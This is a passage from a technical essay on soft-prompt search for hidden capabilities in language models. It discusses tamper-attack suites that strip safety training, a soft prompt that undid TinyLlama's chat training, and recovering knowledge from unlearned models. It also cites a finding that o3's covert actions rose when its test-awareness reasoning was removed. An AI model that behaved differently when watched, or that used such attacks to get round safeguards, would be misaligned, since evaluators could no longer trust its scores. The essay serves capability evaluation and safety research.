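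These vectors also do not count as soft prompts because they act inside the network, so the objection to LoRA applies to them too. The method is better used to suggest hidden capabilities to test for. If a vector makes a model reason in steps or write in an unexpected language, the evaluator can write a specification for that behaviour and run an ordinary soft-prompt search on it. An obvious next experiment would be to apply the unsupervised objective directly to input embeddings, but the optimisation might favour strange inputs that disturb the later layers without producing coherent behaviour.

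### Searching in text first

Most automated red-teaming looks for text prompts. HarmBench, published in 2024, is a common framework for comparing automated attacks and the refusals meant to withstand them. Hossain and colleagues note that it covers only attacks through prompts. Anthropic's more recent Petri and Bloom let an auditor model talk with the target over several turns. This is an advantage over soft-prompt search as tested so far, because a behaviour may appear only after a long exchange.

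Li and colleagues trained a separate language model, the investigator, to write prompts for a target they specify. The target can be an exact string or a rubric, meaning a written criterion that another model checks. They first gave ordinary prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, the model under investigation, and collected its responses. They then trained the investigator on the reversed pairs, so that it learned to guess the prompt from the response. In the next step, the investigator proposed several prompts for each desired response $y$. Li and colleagues preferred the prompt $x$ under which the target model gave $y$ the higher probability, and trained the investigator towards the preferred prompts. The quantity they wanted to raise was

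$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $p_m$ is the target model's probability. This is the same quantity that soft-prompt search raises by gradient descent, but the investigator needs only the probabilities and no gradients.

The investigator kept producing prompts that told the target to repeat the desired text. Li and colleagues therefore penalised prompts similar to those from earlier rounds, and the investigator then found other kinds, such as topic headings that led naturally to the desired text. It succeeded more than 80% of the time for hallucinations (confident false statements) and the behaviours from the psychology manual.

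The repetition trick shows why it helps to use readable prompts in capability tests. If a prompt contains the answer, the model's success proves only that it can copy, and anyone who reads the prompt will notice. A soft prompt could also contain the answer, but its vectors are unreadable, so an evaluator needs further tests to find out. A successful text prompt also shows what an ordinary user could make the model do, since users can type text into a chat window but not a soft prompt.

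Text search also takes less computation to repeat. Training an investigator takes considerable computation, but the trained investigator can then write prompts for a new target without another optimisation. A soft-prompt search usually starts again for every capability, so a suite with hundreds of targets can't run it on all of them at every prompt length.

The soft-prompt search takes a lot of compute, so it is worth running only when its result could change the conclusion. If a text prompt already passes the threshold on held-out items, the model has the skill for the purposes of the decision, and a soft prompt would only measure how accessible that skill is. The search is worth running when text prompts fail but a missed capability would be serious, or when the best text score falls just short of the threshold. A suspicious pattern can also justify it, such as a model doing well on advanced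 chemistry but badly on a simpler, hazardous part of the subject. If the evaluator has neither trustworthy answers nor a reliable grader, she should fix the specification before running the search.

Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which is another reason to search beyond text prompts. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that covert actions by OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.2% to 24.2% of cases when experimenters removed reasoning in which the model considered whether it was in a test. A model that behaves differently under test does not necessarily hide skills as well, but the result makes it harder to treat a poor score on a recognisable test as the model's best effort. A soft-prompt search directly optimises the probability of the right answer, so it may succeed even when the model has recognised the test.

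### What TamperBench adds

Hossain and colleagues have solved several of the engineering problems in building an automated red-teaming suite. The user supplies a model and a list of attacks, and a single script runs the attacks, scores the results and saves them. Every attack must declare its settings. The same structure accepts new attacks, defences and tests, so an evaluator could add a capability search without rebuilding the rest.

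One study tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. Eight of the attacks retrain the model's weights, some on harmful data and some on harmless data that may weaken safeguards by accident. The ninth optimises a soft prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Because a retraining attack weakened by badly chosen settings would make a model look safe, the Optuna software ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with one of the eight retraining attacks, or 6,720 in total. The trials varied settings such as the step size and the number of steps, and Optuna used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones.

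Hossain and colleagues ran no tuning trials for the soft-prompt attack because each run took about seven to eight times as much compute as a run of a retraining attack. They ran it once per model with settings from earlier work: 20 vectors, 100 steps and signed gradient descent. Forty trials per model would have taken as much compute as 280 to 320 retraining runs, about the same as the other eight attacks together.

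At least one attack on every model tested removed much of its safety training and left its abilities largely intact. The soft-prompt attack had comparatively mild effects on models of seven to eight billion parameters, but it was the only attack that was not tuned, so the comparison is weak evidence of how strong such attacks could be.

Hossain and colleagues also limited how much an attack could reduce a model's general ability. After the 40 trials, they discarded any in which the score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, had fallen by more than 10% of its original value. From the rest, they chose the trial with the most harmful replies. Without this cap, the selection sometimes favoured a broken model that no longer refused anything but was also of little use. In the most extreme example, full retraining reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59%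 to 18%. They describe the cap as a practical safeguard against overfitting to the harmfulness score, and acknowledge that an attack can succeed without meeting it.

MMLU-Pro was tested as a stand-in for general ability. In 28 cases, the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%. Scores on four other tests, covering mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions, also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those cases. Changes in ability were only weakly related to changes in harmfulness, so a suite has to measure both.

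In a capability search, a fixed cap would reject some valid positive results. A soft prompt might make a model solve grids but leave it unable to answer questions about history. The model has still solved the grids, and removing the prompt restores its other abilities because the weights never changed. But the evaluator should run the general test with the soft prompt in place and report the change, because it helps to distinguish a prompt that makes the model more willing to use its skills from one that forces it into a single narrow kind of output. The 10% cap also makes sense for soft prompts if the question is whether a user could get broad help from a model with its refusals removed.

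### Transfer between models and the cost of a search

Developers produce many checkpoints of a model, and evaluators would like to search once and reuse the same soft prompt on all of them. Unlike a text prompt, which another model can still process, a soft prompt consists of vectors in one model's embedding space. Another model may use those vectors differently or have embeddings of a different length.

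Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, measured how badly this can go. They compressed Llama2-7b, which has 32 layers, into a two-layer model by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. They found soft prompts for the small model and inserted them unchanged into the large one. They also tested POST, their method for adapting the vectors to the large model:

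| Accuracy of Llama2-7b (%) | No soft prompt | Vectors moved unchanged | Vectors adapted with POST | Vectors trained on Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 78.7 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 94.8 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 44.5 | 41.7 | 61.2 | 72.0 |
| News topics (AriseTV) | 76.6 | 54.2 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| Opinions (MPQA) | 53.1 | 33.0 | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| Finding a film's director | 70.8 | 43.6 | 75.7 | 92.3 |
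| Finding a film's genre | 51.3 | 50.5 | 61.4 | 89.4 |

The vectors did worse than no soft prompt on all six tasks when moved to another model unchanged. An evaluator who saw a transferred soft prompt fail would therefore learn nothing about the second model's skills.

POST starts from the small model's vectors and continues to optimise them on the large model, using public texts in place of the original task data. Its loss combines two aims:

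$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_1+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_2$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ makes the large model's predictions with its prompt resemble the small model's predictions with the original prompt. $\mathcal{L}_2$ makes the prompt change the large model's predictions in the way it changed the small model's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. For each classification task, the table shows the result from the better of two public datasets. These results were always better than those without a soft prompt, but 5 to 28 percentage points below those from direct training.

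POST was not designed to find hidden capabilities and is poorly suited to it. Wang and colleagues deliberately made the small model weak and trained it to imitate the large model on ordinary books. The small model would probably never learn a skill that the large model does not show in ordinary text, so searching the small model would not reveal that skill. POST also needs gradients from the large model, which removes most of its appeal to an evaluator who cannot get them.

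Two checkpoints of the same model are much more alike than a 32-layer model and its two-layer imitation, so moving vectors between them may work better. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect support. They compared the distilled model with another two-layer model that had the same starting weights and similar scores but had not been trained to imitate Llama2-7b. After the same transfer step, prompts from the distilled model did better on all five tasks, by 15.5 points on tweets and 4.6 on film reviews, so internal similarity helps. An evaluator can try the old vectors on a new checkpoint first, since this requires only generation. If they pass, she has a positive result on that checkpoint. If they fail, she can start a new search from them, and should also run one from fresh starting values in case the first search gets stuck.

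Training time depends on the size of the dataset as much as the size of the model. On one A100, a data-centre graphics card, Wang and colleagues needed 368 minutes to train a soft prompt for GPT2-XL on the AriseTV news data, and 2,660 minutes, or about 44 hours, on the film reviews. GPT2-XL has roughly 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A capability search over a few hundred items would need far fewer steps per pass through the data, but the suite has to repeat the search for every combination of capability, prompt length, starting point and checkpoint. With four lengths and five starting points, each capability needs 20 searches for each checkpoint.

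Running a found prompt takes little compute, but the serving software may not support it. A server designed for text accepts tokens and looks up their embeddings itself, so there is no place to insert other vectors. The evaluator needs either software that accepts embeddings directly or a workaround, such as adding placeholder tokens to the vocabulary and storing the soft prompt's vectors as their embeddings. An ordinary text request can then use the soft prompt by including those tokens. The evaluator should also check that the rest of the embedding table is unchanged and that the server gives the same answers as the software that ran the search.

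### Access to gradients and custody of the results

Anyone with enough hardware can run the search on an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model controls access to its gradients. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes, where appropriate, gradients, activations and logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities). In-house teams are therefore best placed to run soft-prompt search, and they also have the computing power.

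Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive, at a minimum, the model's full reasoning text, its intermediate activations, permission to fine-tune it and versions with fewer safeguards. That list does not include gradients. A fine-tuning service gives the evaluator a changed model, whereas a soft prompt tests the original one. Activations show what the network computed, but not how a small change in the input would alter the answer. Apollo Research also recommends that outsiders receive the same kinds of access that in-house evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Under that rule, outsiders could claim access to gradients only if the developer's own evaluators had used them.

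Some of the other items on the list would reduce the need for gradients. A version of the model without refusal training answers many requests that the public version declines, so plain text prompts can reveal much of the knowledge that refusals hide. This version does not help if the capability appears only with unusual wording or if something other than refusal training suppresses it.

A developer could also run the search as a service without sharing the gradients. Wang and colleagues mention that NVIDIA's NeMo interface already offers soft-prompt tuning on a model the provider hosts. The customer has to send the provider the training data, which is a drawback for businesses with private records and for evaluators. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train the next model on them. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can send only the search items at first, release the held-out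 items after the developer has frozen the vectors, and replace them before the next test. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments for sensitive kinds of access, which could protect the questions as well as the model.

Someone then has to store the vectors. A soft prompt of 10 vectors with 4,096 numbers each takes up about 80 kilobytes, small enough to attach to an email. If it draws hazardous knowledge out of an open-weight model, anyone with the prompt and the model's weights can use it immediately. For a closed model, the vectors are of little use as long as the public interface accepts only text. Unchanged vectors work poorly on a second model, which offers some protection against wider use. That protection is weaker than it seems, because POST adapted prompts to a new model with fewer than 100 public examples.

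The vectors can also reveal something about the questions used to train them. Wang and colleagues tested this with a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. For a soft prompt trained on film reviews, the attack scored 0.561 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding calibrated noise during training lowered this to 0.526. The leak is slight, and the attack only tests examples the attacker already has. Still, an evaluator whose search items contain confidential or dangerous material should store the soft prompt as carefully as the items themselves. A public report can give the scores, prompt length and search settings without releasing the vectors, and an authorised second evaluator can check the result in the same protected environment.

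## Prompt length as a measure of how accessible a capability is

Nordby proposed measuring how accessible a capability is by running the search at several prompt lengths and using the loss at each length. If one soft-prompt vector makes a model repeat a word endlessly, repetition is close to what the model already does. If a thousand vectors still don't produce legal chess moves, that skill is either hard to reach or missing. An evaluator could track this measure across checkpoints and notice a dangerous skill becoming more accessible while ordinary prompts still fail to produce it.

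### Conditional distance and conditional saturation

Nordby treats each token in a prompt as a condition that narrows the model's output. Ordinary tokens are inefficient conditions for any one task because their embeddings have to serve all kinds of text, whereas the search puts as much information as it can into each vector. Nordby therefore uses the number of vectors as a rough measure of how much information the model needs in its input before it shows the behaviour.

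Let $L(M,D,n)$ be the loss of model $M$ on task data $D$ with a soft prompt of $n$ vectors, and let $T$ be the loss that counts as success. The conditional distance is the smallest number of vectors that is enough:

$$C(M,D,T)=\min_{n\in\mathbb{N}}\{\,n \mid L(M,D,n)\le T\,\}$$

If no length reaches $T$, the behaviour may be impossible to elicit with any input, or the search may have failed. A poor search can only make the measured loss too high, so apart from sampling error, the measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance. A measured distance of 64 shows that 64 vectors are enough, but a better search might have needed only 10. A large measured distance is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous skill is hard to elicit.

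Because his tasks had no natural threshold, Nordby relied mainly on conditional saturation, the length beyond which another vector brings no meaningful improvement. The formula in his paper is

$$S(M,D)=\min_{n\in\mathbb{N}}\{\,n \mid L(M,D,n+1)-L(M,D,n)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the smallest improvement that counts. The subtraction is the wrong way round. When an extra vector lowers the loss, the difference is negative, and every negative number is below a positive $\epsilon$. For the smallest model on chess, the first vector cut the loss from 2.99 to 1.95. The printed difference is −1.04, so the formula declares saturation before the prompt has a single vector. Reversing the two terms gives the rule that the paper's text describes:

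$$S(M,D)=\min_{n\in\mathbb{N}}\{\,n \mid L(M,D,n)-L(M,D,n+1)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The improvement from the first vector is now 1.04, and the rule moves on to longer prompts.

Applying the corrected rule still takes some interpretation, because the only consecutive lengths Nordby tested were 0 and 1. He tested 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 vectors, and for chess also 256, 512 and 1,024. One can use the total improvement from each tested length to the next, or divide that improvement by the number of vectors added. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the smallest model saturates on chess at 512 vectors under the first method, which agrees with Nordby's own reading, and at 16 under the second, because going from 16 to 64 vectors lowers the loss by only 0.004 per vector.

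### Nordby's experiments

Nordby ran six tasks on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. For five of them he used Pythia, a family of open language models, in versions with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He left the largest out of the chess task so that he could test very long prompts. For the sixth task he used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for each number of vectors, with the middle Pythia model left out:

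| Task and model | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a nine-token string, Pythia 70m | 13.3 | 6.42 | 2.37 | 1.16 | 0.005 |
| Repeating a nine-token string, Pythia 410m | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Skipping eight tokens ahead, Pythia 70m | 27.8 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 9.75 |
| Skipping eight tokens ahead, Pythia 410m | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Pathfinding, Pythia 70m | 4.00 | 1.15 | 0.761 | 0.678 | 0.638 |
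| Pathfinding, Pythia 410m | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predicting ordinary text (the Pile), Pythia 70m | 3.41 | 3.43 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.41 |
| Predicting ordinary text (the Pile), Pythia 410m | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Predicting web text, TinyLlama before chat training | 2.3097 | 2.3423 | 2.2916 | 2.2863 | 2.2848 |
| Predicting web text, TinyLlama after chat training | 2.3342 | 2.3535 | 2.3071 | 2.2958 | 2.2935 |

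Repetition was meant to be easy. The prompts had to make a model endlessly repeat a string of one, five or nine tokens, the longest being "the great and terrible meowster jones". For the one-token string, a single vector gave the 70-million model a loss of 1.81 and the 410-million model a loss of 0.158, which correspond to typical probabilities of 16% and 85% for the right token. Four vectors brought the loss for this string close to zero in all three models, while the nine-token string took 64. So far the measure behaves as hoped, since a longer string takes more vectors to specify.

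The five-token string does not fit the pattern. With 64 vectors, the smallest model still had a loss of 0.32 on it, compared with 0.005 on the nine-token string. At a threshold of 0.1, the longer string would have a distance of 64, but 64 vectors would not be enough for the shorter one. Nordby blames unstable training and thinks better settings and more computation would very likely have removed the anomaly.

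Token skipping gives uncertain evidence that larger models need fewer vectors. In this task the model has to predict a token several places beyond the usual next one. At a distance of eight, a single vector gave the 410-million-parameter model 93% of the improvement it got from 64 vectors, compared with 37% for the 70-million-parameter model. But the losses are so high that the models may not be looking ahead at all. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would have a loss of 10.8, and a model can do better than that by favouring common tokens. Nordby suspects from the sample outputs, one of which was a comma, that the prompts were pushing the models to do this. If so, the result mainly shows that a single vector can easily push the larger model towards common tokens.

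Ordinary text prediction was a check on the method. Pythia's developers had already trained the models on this task with the same text collection, the Pile, so a soft prompt should not have helped. It didn't improve the loss at any length. An improvement would have suggested that the models normally predict less well than they can. On RedPajama v2, a collection of web text, the 410-million-parameter model's loss fell only from 3.00 to 2.99. Nordby concludes that no prompt of the tested lengths fully adapts the models to the new text. However, web text may just be harder to predict than the Pile, and a prompt could not remove that difference.

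The TinyLlama task tested whether a soft prompt can undo training. Nordby searched for prompts that return the chat version to plain text prediction, as a stand-in for bypassing safety training. He also trained prompts for the original version, since both models had to adjust to RedPajama. Without a soft prompt, the chat model's loss was 0.0245 above the original's. With a 64-vector soft prompt for each model, the gap was 0.0087, nearly two-thirds smaller.

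Nordby takes this as evidence that fine-tuning is often shallow. The loss figures are weak evidence, because the two versions barely differed on web text to begin with. The sample outputs show a clearer change. In one, the system message was an instruction to give cruel and unhelpful replies, and the user asked for the worst thing about the bank Goldman Sachs. The chat model instead wrote itself a question about the best things about General Electric and answered it. With the soft prompt, it produced a sarcastic outburst about the bank's executives. Even with the soft prompt, the chat model wrote dialogues far more often than the original model did, probably because few dialogues came up during the search, so suppressing them would have improved its results very little.

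### What a threshold does to the result

The chess results cover the widest range of lengths:

| Vectors | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Pythia 70m | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Loss of Pythia 160m | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 | 0.944 | 0.9215 | 0.9101 |

Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at 1.05. The 70-million-parameter model fails with 64 vectors but passes with 256. The 160-million-parameter model passes with 64, so by this measure the task is four times more accessible to the larger model.

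That ratio depends heavily on the threshold. At 1.15, both models need 64 vectors, so the capability appears equally accessible in each. At 0.95, the larger model needs 256 and the smaller one never reaches the threshold. Nothing about chess makes 1.05 a better choice than 1.15, so an evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the losses can make the two models look alike or very different.

The wide spacing of the tested lengths adds to the uncertainty. If the loss falls steadily with length, the distance at a threshold of 1.05 is between 65 and 256 vectors for the smaller model and between 17 and 64 for the larger, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1 to 15. Repeatedly testing the length halfway between the longest failure and the shortest success would narrow this range. Starting from 64 and 256, finding the smaller model's exact distance would take about eight more searches.

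### Where the measure breaks down

This shortcut works only if the loss falls steadily, which it often does not. The chat version of TinyLlama had a loss of 2.3342 with no soft prompt, 2.3535 with one vector and 2.3071 with four. Because the first vector raises the loss, even the corrected saturation rule stops at zero and misses the improvement at four. If the evaluator instead starts at one vector and compares each tested length with the next, the rule gives a length of 16 vectors for an $\epsilon$ of 0.01.

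Nordby saw the same small rise with short prompts in ordinary text prediction and thinks noisy or unfinished training may be responsible. But even a perfect search might show a rise at one vector, because the model was built for input without a soft prompt and there may be no single vector that leaves its predictions unchanged.

Rises occur at greater lengths too. When the 160-million model had to skip two tokens, its loss was 8.53 with four vectors, 8.97 with 16 and 8.45 with 64. In pathfinding, the 410-million model did better with 16 vectors than with 64, so its best tested length says little about where saturation would lie after a longer search. A safer rule compares each length with the best result at any greater length:

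$$S'(M,D)=\min_{n}\Big\{\,n \;\Big|\; L(M,D,n)-\min_{m>n}L(M,D,m)\le\epsilon\,\Big\}$$

For the TinyLlama chat model, the rule gives 16 vectors with $\epsilon=0.01$, whether or not the evaluator includes zero. The suite must run all the longer searches before applying the rule, and the answer still depends on the longest prompt tested.

A more serious problem is that the loss can fall without the skill appearing. Nordby wrote chess moves as a starting square followed by a destination, such as e2e4. A model that learns only to alternate letters and digits will predict such text better, even if it cannot tell which moves are legal. Nordby gave the 160-million-parameter model 1,024 vectors, asked for play at a rating of nearly 2,300 and let it continue a game from the database. The model's output was almost in the right format, but the moves were invalid. Many other samples turned into unrelated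 text, including Japanese characters.

From this, and from the hundreds of vectors needed, Nordby infers that the models may have no significant hidden skill at chess. He suggests that the vectors combine existing mechanisms that improve surface features such as formatting. He also allows that the models might have a skill tied to a different notation, and that no soft prompt could both translate the moves and elicit the skill. The loss curve is compatible with either explanation.

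Pathfinding shows the same problem at the other end of the scale. With one vector, the 70-million-parameter model had a loss of 1.15, well below the 1.79 expected from random choice among the six answer letters. Yet in the published sample, its moves had little to do with the grid. A threshold of 1.2 would give all three Pythia models a distance of one vector, which would class pathfinding as trivially accessible. Even with 64 vectors, the 410-million-parameter model's output wrongly labelled one grid both unsolvable and finished, though another sample was right apart from a stray line break.

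### Comparing models of different sizes

Prompt length would be most valuable as a measure if evaluators could use it to compare a new model with older and smaller ones, but vectors differ in size between models. Each Pythia embedding has 512 numbers in the 70-million-parameter version and 768 in the 160-million version. At the chess threshold of 1.05, the smaller model's prompt has 256 vectors, or 131,072 numbers, and the larger model's has 64 vectors, or 49,152 numbers. The smaller model's prompt is thus 4 times as long counted in vectors but 2.7 times as long counted in numbers. Embedding sizes vary much more among Llama models, from 2,048 numbers in the one-billion-parameter version to 16,384 in the 405-billion version.

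Models differ in how much they can extract from a vector, so counting numbers instead of vectors does not solve the problem. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, made models reproduce a passage from a single trained vector, and the longest passages ranged from 80 tokens for Pythia-160M to 1,568 for Llama-3.1-8B. This capacity does not always grow with model size, since Pythia-2.8B reproduced fewer tokens than Pythia-1.4B. A larger model may need fewer vectors because each vector conveys more, not because the skill is closer to the model's ordinary behaviour.

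Counting trained parameters would be a worse measure for chess, because the small networks that generate 1,024 conditional vectors for the 70-million-parameter model have about 68 million trainable parameters in total, nearly as many as the model itself.

Larger models also tend to need fewer vectors on SuperGLUE, as they do on Nordby's tasks. Lester and colleagues found that most sizes of T5 needed more than one vector to do well, while the 11-billion-parameter version gave strong results with just one. They suggested that a larger model needs less of a signal to produce a behaviour. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) treats the same pattern as a weakness of the method, which works less well on small models. If a small model needs 256 vectors, an evaluator might therefore conclude from the first explanation that the skill is hard to access, or from the second that the search works poorly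 on that model.

Training budgets also complicate the comparison. Within each task, Nordby trained every model and prompt length for the same number of steps, although longer prompts can take longer to converge. Very long prompts also depend on the model attending accurately to every vector, so poor results at 1,024 vectors may reflect a limit on attention. He also warns that differences between datasets can affect the loss, as with RedPajama. An evaluator can make the searches more comparable by tuning the step size for each length and training until the loss levels off, but this takes much more compute.

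The best prompt length also depends on where the vectors go. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* compared prompts of up to eight vectors for models that process images. On aerial pictures of airports, longer prompts made the results worse with one placement and steadily better with another. On another dataset, eight vectors lowered the score from 27.6 to 5.9, so the paper recommends including a test with no vectors in every comparison. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy did not rise steadily with the length of transferred prompts on RoBERTa-base. On one set of film reviews, it was 76% with 5 vectors, 84% with 100 and 80% with 200.

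Comparisons are most reliable between checkpoints of the same model, with vectors in the same place and the same search budget. Because the embedding size is then constant, a large change in distance is more likely to reflect a change in the model. But further training can also alter how well the model responds to soft prompts in general, so the evaluator should measure a few harmless reference skills as well as the dangerous one. If the distance falls for all of them, the model has probably become easier to steer, and the dangerous skill may not have become more accessible in particular.

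No published study appears to have repeated Nordby's measurement on larger models. Researchers have since trained soft prompts for models with billions of parameters, but for other purposes. Erkan, for example, describes benchmark tests that fixed the prompt length at 10 vectors, on models including one with seven billion parameters. Such work shows that the search can be run at that scale, but it can't show whether the shortest sufficient length is a useful measure there. Apart from TinyLlama, the evidence for conditional distance comes from models with at most 410 million parameters.

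### What a suite could report instead

The easiest improvement is to publish the whole curve, with the held-out result at every tested length and the spread over several starting points. Readers can then apply their own threshold and see a rise that a single number would not show. They can also disregard a difference between two lengths when it is smaller than the spread.

The suite should also measure task success instead of loss wherever a grader can judge it. The distance is then the smallest number of vectors with which the model solves a set share of held-out items, such as 80% of grids. For chess, the suite could report the share of legal moves and, separately, how good the legal moves are. Success rates are noisier than losses. With 100 items and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring lengths mean little.

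Erkan scores knowledge and format separately, whereas a loss combines them. The knowledge score measures whether the answer is right in any format, and the format score measures whether the format is right regardless of the answer. Over 80 steps of training, the format score rose to between 90% and 100% while the knowledge score stayed flat. A loss on the full reference answers could have fallen over the same period, and an evaluator who saw only the loss might have mistaken that fall for a gain in knowledge.

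For tasks without a natural threshold, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers a relative one. The study measured how many parameters researchers must train to recover a given share of the gap between a pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, fitted the results across model sizes and families. Those experiments trained parameters of the model, so their figures do not carry over to soft prompts, but the threshold does:

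$$T=L_0-0.95\,(L_0-L_{\mathrm{FT}})$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss without a soft prompt and $L_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the loss after full fine-tuning. The evaluator has to do a fine-tuning run, and if that run teaches the model something new, the threshold may be unreachable with any soft prompt.

One could also replace vectors with bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the loss on each of $n$ training examples at the moment the learner first meets it, before any update on that example. From this they subtract what $n$ new examples would cost after training:

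$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^{*})$$

The term $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ after training on only the earlier examples, and $\theta^*$ are the final trained values. In a soft-prompt search, these values would be the prompt's vectors. Suppose the losses on four examples, each measured before the search trains on that example, are 3.0, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and the finished prompt has a test loss of 0.3. The excess description length is the sum of the four losses, 5.6, minus four times the test loss, 1.2. The result is 4.4, or about 6.3 bits after dividing by $\ln 2$. This is how much generally useful information the search extracted from the examples.

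*Bits That Count* applied this quantity to fine-tuning across several model families and sizes, which makes it a promising unit for comparing models with different embeddings. Nordby's searches never completed a full pass through a dataset, so each batch was presumably new to the prompt, and his training logs could provide the first losses without further runs. But the quantity depends on the optimiser and its settings, as prompt length does. It can also be negative when training oscillates or overfits, so it would not have helped with his unstable repetition runs.

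All of these figures describe access through vectors. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures access through text by asking each question in many phrasings and measuring accessibility separately for each question. The resulting profile can distinguish two models with nearly the same score if one answers reliably and the other answers only with certain wordings. A suite could report this profile alongside the soft-prompt curve. A skill that appears with one vector but with none of the tested phrasings would be a good candidate for a longer search in text.

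## Tests on models whose hidden knowledge or skill is known

Nordby's search failed to get legal chess moves out of a small model, but he couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill or the search had missed it. To measure how often a search misses, researchers need models with a hidden ability that they have already verified in some other way. Any failure on such a model is a miss, so the method's miss rate is the share of these models on which it fails.

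To create these test models, researchers can train a model to forget something it knew, which is called unlearning, or train it to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Unlearning is the weaker test of a search. A correct and specific answer shows that some knowledge survived, but a failed search may mean that the unlearning worked. With a password, the experimenter can enter it to confirm that the skill is still there.

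### Knowledge a model was trained to forget

Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 wrote 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather, and a program marked a reply correct if it contained the right keyword. The search optimised the soft prompts only to make the model begin its replies with affirmative openings, which did not contain the answers.

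Schwinn and colleagues scored the attacks cumulatively. With $n$ questions and a set $R_i$ of replies to question $i$, whose correct answer is $a_i$, the cumulative success rate is

$$\mathrm{CU}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i,\qquad \delta_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ appears in } R_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One correct reply in a hundred therefore earns full credit for the question. The argument for this rule is that information is not safely deleted if a persistent user can still get it out. The main results were:

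| Model and method | Attempts that count | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, ordinary prompt | One | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, ordinary prompt | One | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, repeated sampling | Any of 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompts, final layer only | Any of 100 | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, best soft prompts, all layers | Any of 100, at every layer | 30.9% |
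| Unlearned model, soft prompts and repeated sampling combined | Any attempt | 38.2% |

The original model scored 34.5% with only one attempt at each question, and would probably have scored much higher with 100. The 30.9% is therefore probably not an almost complete recovery, and the combined attack's 38.2% doesn't mean that the unlearned model knows more than the original.

The 30.9% also depends on reading text out of the intermediate layers. Schwinn and colleagues converted the activations at every layer into words, as if each layer were the last. At this size, Llama 2 has 32 layers, so a question could have up to 3,200 chances to count as answered. A user sees only the output of the final layer, where the best soft prompts reached 25.5%. That is slightly less than plain repeated sampling, by about one question out of 55.

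In single attempts, soft prompts that triggered the affirmative opening produced correct replies 9.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for repeated sampling. On this measure, the search recovered about a fifth of the gap between the unlearned and the original model, compared with nearly nine-tenths on the cumulative score with all layers. The 9.7% excludes attempts that did not trigger the opening, so it may still overstate the search's success.

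Longer prompts did worse. With the final layer only, a shared soft prompt scored 25.5% with one or five vectors and 16.4% with 20. Prompts optimised for a single question scored 20%, 16.4% and 14.5% at the same three lengths. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a longer prompt can make the affirmative opening likely without making the model continue with the right fact. This is a problem for any measure based on prompt length, because an evaluator who starts with 20 vectors to be safe may miss knowledge that one vector would have brought out.

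Schwinn and colleagues also trained a shared prompt on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest. It answered 28.6% of the new questions when they read all layers and 23.8% when they read only the final layer. A prompt trained on half of the questions answered only 17.9% of the other half. They conclude that fewer training questions work better, but 17.9% is five correct answers out of about 28, so chance could account for much of the difference. Success on new questions matters more, because vectors optimised for other questions are unlikely to contain the answers.

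The second test used the TOFU questions, which concern invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues taught Llama 2 this material and then applied two unlearning methods. They scored replies with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies to ordinary prompts scored 0.28 and 0.26 on the two unlearned models, while replies to soft prompts scored between 0.49 and 0.54. Shared prompts tested on new questions produced scores from 0.46 to 0.52.

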